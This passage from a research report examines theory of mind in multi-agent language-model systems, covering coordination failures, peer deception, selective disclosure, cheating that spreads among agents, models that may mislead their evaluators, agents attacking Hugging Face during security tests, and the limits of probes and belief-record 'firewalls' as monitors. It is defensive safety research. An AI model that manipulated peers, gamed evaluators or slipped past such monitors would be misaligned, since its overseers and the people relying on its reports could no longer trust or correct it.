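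In this hypothetical example, the company could also prevent the failure without theory of mind, by requiring the pricing agent to announce every change before the inventory agent places an order. But somebody has to foresee the need for each such rule, and agents are useful largely because they can handle unexpected situations.

The experiments support the general concern. In the word game, models playing the tailor often assumed that the surgeon knew they were tailors, although they were told otherwise in the prompt. A similar mistake in a workplace could be dangerous as well as wasteful. If a personnel agent wrongly assumes that the agent managing user accounts knows an employee has been dismissed, the employee may keep access to the company's systems.

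### Street's case for and against better theory of mind

Better theory of mind should reduce these failures but could also make manipulation more effective. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) finds the same tension in models that deal with people. Inaccurate theory of mind leads a model to pursue the wrong goal, while accurate theory of mind can help or harm, depending on how the model uses it.

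A user who writes "Help me file my tax return" may want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how taxes work, and a model that infers the user's goal can give much better help. A wrong inference could lead a model to mistake a user's complaints about their boss for a wish to resign, and to send a resignation letter. Even a correct inference can do harm, for instance if the model works out what a user would like to hear and says only that.

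Street suggests that a model working with a group could use theory of mind to predict how a decision would affect each person and to arbitrate between their goals. It might advise one of several co-writers to soften a comment because it expects the others to take offence. But such advice is hard to check if it depends on feelings that the model inferred and the co-writers never expressed.

The evidence on whether theory of mind makes people kinder is mixed. Children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, but children who lead bullying have better theory of mind than their followers and victims. In simulated negotiations, agents that reason at a higher order do better than those one order below, up to about the fifth order. Street worries that people without access to such agents would be at a disadvantage, and that people could not follow reasoning much beyond five orders.

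Unlike the worry about unequal access, the worry about unreadable reasoning depends on very deep nesting. It has less support, since deeper reasoning is not always better. In rock-paper-scissors, a player has to think exactly one step further than the opponent, and Mu and colleagues' agents coordinated badly when both thought equally far ahead. Street also notes that thoughts and feelings change, so a system that adjusts to them can quickly become misaligned again. Agents that model other agents have the same problem. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's beliefs about an opponent became less responsive to evidence over a long game.

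### True beliefs can mislead too

Models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, but this is little evidence about their honesty. People showed the same pattern, and they are capable of deceiving one another. The gap reflects the extra work of hiding something from a character. Slater and colleagues call it "a positive signal" for alignment, but they also caution that the goals came without motives, so the results do not show when a model would choose to deceive.

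False beliefs may also be easier to create in practice than in these tasks. All the characters started in one room and noticed everything that happened around them, so a player had to arrange for one of them to miss an event. Software agents often cannot see one another's work. If the cleanup agent moves a file, the coding agent will have a false belief about where the file is until it receives a message about the move.

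Even a model that could never create a false belief could manipulate a peer by choosing which facts to disclose. In Moore and colleagues' game, the persuader wins by disclosing two facts and withholding two others that would change the target's mind.

### Would weaker theory of mind help?

If it is dangerous for a model to understand a peer accurately, developers could try to make that understanding less accurate. Nguyen suggests looking for ways to keep the useful parts of theory of mind while reducing the risks, such as making a model unlearn certain abilities, editing its activations or training it to resist attacks on its internal states. These are research proposals, and the survey reports no tests of them for this purpose.

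A model with weaker theory of mind could still persuade others. o3 persuaded many people while asking them almost no questions, and cheating spread among agents that saw only one another's code. Weakening theory of mind would mainly make it harder for a model to manipulate peers that check what they are told against what they already know.

Removing theory of mind without harming a model's other abilities may also be difficult. Models seem to track outdated beliefs with much the same attention heads that they use for outdated photographs and copied Python lists, so disabling those heads could damage ordinary reasoning. Disturbing the parameters that *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* identified impaired language understanding as well as theory of mind.

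Better theory of mind might make agents safer. *A ToM inspired agenda for AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it could help defenders more than attackers, because a defender only has to recognise hostile intent, while an attacker has to keep up a deception and adapt it as the conversation goes on. The post presents this as a hypothesis that needs to be tested in experiments.

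Recognising hostile intent is not always the easier task, though. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the wolves hidden among them. One wolf truthfully accuses another. The villagers eliminate the accused wolf and conclude that the accuser is on their side. To see through the trick, a villager has to realise that the accuser expected the villagers to draw that conclusion, which takes second-order reasoning.

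Training can help an attacker. The small Qwen model in *Playing Along* became three times as successful at fooling its peer after training that rewarded it only for estimating what the peer knew. Researchers would need to train the peer similarly to find out which side gains more.

### What a model says about its peers

Developers can learn about what a capable model thinks its peers know by asking it. The probabilities such models state are fairly good measures of the beliefs their choices imply, at least on yes-or-no questions. But in the games Sobotka and colleagues studied, the activations of three open-weight models usually represented an opponent more accurately than the models' answers did. This was still true when the researchers presented the games as financial decisions or as a search for a corporate spy. They warn that a test based on stated beliefs can make a model look better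 or worse than it is.

Newer models state more accurate beliefs, which should narrow this gap. But a model could still state one belief and act on another, or mislead its evaluators. Nguyen raises the possibility of misled evaluators specifically for tests of theory of mind, because a model that is good at modelling minds may be able to tell what its evaluators hope to see.

Private reasoning is not conclusive evidence either. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a classifier on the words in the deceptive agent's reasoning, it did no better than chance at predicting whether the agent meant to keep a promise. That result is uncertain because the data contained only 25 cases in which the agent meant to keep its promise. Developers can reasonably use a model's statements about a peer as evidence if they also check them against what the peer knew and what the model then did.

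### Testing agents together

Developers cannot show that a group of agents is safe by testing each agent alone. For example, few of Vaid's agents cheated when alone, but nearly all did after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with simulations, then running realistic tests in isolation, then a limited trial, and continuing to monitor the agents in full use.

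One proposed test of theory of mind has each agent write down, before it acts, what it expects every other agent to do. A monitor then compares these forecasts with what happens. In the retail example, the inventory agent might wrongly predict that the pricing agent will lower its prices, and the comparison would reveal the error before the company bought any consoles.

The forecasts could change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. GPT-4.1 earned about 50% more in the inspection game when it had to predict the employer's move first. A system that passes the test with forecasts may therefore do worse without them, so the company should either keep using them or repeat the test without them. A good forecast also does not guarantee a good decision, since the pricing agent could correctly predict a huge order and raise the price anyway.

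Testing groups of agents takes a lot of work, because ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and some problems appear only after long interactions. A limited trial can also hide coordination failures if people supervise it more closely than they will supervise the finished system. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor. With a factor of five, a rate of 1% in the simulation becomes an estimate of 5% in use, but this estimate is reliable only if the factor is well chosen.

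The tests can themselves be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking security tests and were supposed to be isolated from one another. Group tests have revealed behaviour that single-agent tests would miss, but how well they predict failures in real use is largely untested.

### Recording why a belief changed

The October 2026 proposal from Li and colleagues would make agents keep an explicit record of their beliefs. Each entry has five parts:

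*b* = (*v*, *u*, *e*, *s*, *r*).

Here *v* is the strength of the belief, *u* its uncertainty, *e* the evidence for it, *s* the reliability of the source, and *r* the belief's vulnerability to manipulation. Suppose the cleanup agent receives a message, apparently from the coding agent, saying that the coding agent already has the new file path. The record would show that the cleanup agent's belief about its peer rests on one message from an unverified sender. A "cognitive firewall" blocks large changes in belief that exploit a vulnerability and lack enough evidence.

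The proposal also limits the influence of a group. A language model, *O*, proposes a new belief in response to a signal *S*, and the system then adds a push towards the group's consensus:

*b*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *O*(*b*<sub>*t*</sub>, *S*) + γλ∇log *P*(*b*<sub>*t*</sub>).

*P* measures how well a belief fits the consensus, the gradient ∇log *P* points towards a better fit, and λ sets the normal strength of the pull in that direction. The factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, falls when the peers share a source, offer little evidence, seem to be coordinating or all belong to one cluster. Six peers who reached an answer independently should therefore count for much more than one peer and five others who copied its answer.

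Li and colleagues built a prototype of the firewall. In a test of deception involving images, a Qwen model gave unsafe responses in 67.9% of 1,013 cases. With the firewall, the rate fell to 8.2%, and the system blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 tests of attacks through tools and memory, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 6.5% to zero, and the system blocked no safe tools.

These results are promising, but neither test was about what one agent believes about another. GPT-4o mini judged the responses in the first test. The paper's evidence on Werewolf comes from a simulation whose random processes the researchers chose. It shows that the rule can work under their assumptions, but not that language models would meet them. The formula for group influence still needs a test with real agents.

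The records would make a system more complicated, and a mistake in one entry could affect later ones. The firewall may block legitimate messages. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a record of which beliefs are easiest to manipulate would threaten users' privacy and could help somebody manipulate them. In their full design, each agent simulates how different messages would change a peer's beliefs, then chooses the one that best serves its own goals. That is planning theory of mind, so a company worried about manipulation might want to adopt the records without this part.

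The record may also be inaccurate, because a language model writes the entries and they may differ from the information that drives its decisions, just as the beliefs it states can. The record would still help investigators trace a false claim from one agent to the next.

### Reading peer representations

Probes make it unnecessary to trust what a model writes. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish rounds in which the deceptive agent chose to break a promise from rounds in which it chose to cooperate but a random error changed its move. The probe separated the two perfectly, while a classifier that used the facts in the prompt did considerably worse.

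This result is weaker evidence for an early warning system than it sounds. The probe read the agent's activations as the agent was stating its choice, so it may have detected only the next word, which a developer could simply have read. To prevent manipulation, a probe would have to detect the plan before the agent sent its misleading message.

Even an accurate probe could raise many false alarms. Suppose one message in a thousand is manipulative, and a probe catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of honest messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would catch 95 of the 100 manipulative ones and flag 4,995 honest ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The probe might still be useful for choosing which conversations to examine more closely.

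Probes also need labelled examples and access to a model's activations, and companies that rent a model from its developer usually do not have that access. Probes read characters' beliefs less accurately after small changes to a story, and steering the beliefs that probes found often did not change how models played. None of the experiments in this report tested whether a probe can catch a frontier model manipulating a peer during real work.

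### Limiting what agents learn about one another

Hiding information about a target can limit a manipulator that depends on it. In Moore and colleagues' game, o3 rarely won once the target bot's knowledge and values were hidden. Hiding this information made much less difference when the targets were people with assigned values, because o3 could persuade many of them without it.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain once agents interact. Shapira and colleagues' method predicted the decisions of unfamiliar agents without access to their instructions, code or any private values in the game. Hiding which earlier games belonged to the same agent made the predictions somewhat worse in bargaining and barely worse in price negotiation. Anonymity would therefore have given those agents little protection from prediction, although the study did not test whether anyone could use the predictions to manipulate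 them.

Limits on communication can also prevent cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that aimed only to maximise their own earnings returned to cooperation after 9% of mutual defections when they could not exchange messages, and after 22% when they could. With messages, an honest agent could explain that a defection had been an error, which its partner could not tell from the move alone.

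Sometimes agents are safer when they know more about their peers. In the game with the death room, telling all the agents that one of them knew the room's location sharply reduced deception in six of eight models. A company might therefore let agents share who has access to what and facts about the task, such as file paths and planned price changes, but hide details that mainly help a manipulator, such as the highest price a buyer would accept. It is an open question whether this division would reduce manipulation without causing more coordination failures, and the retail example would be a good way to test it.
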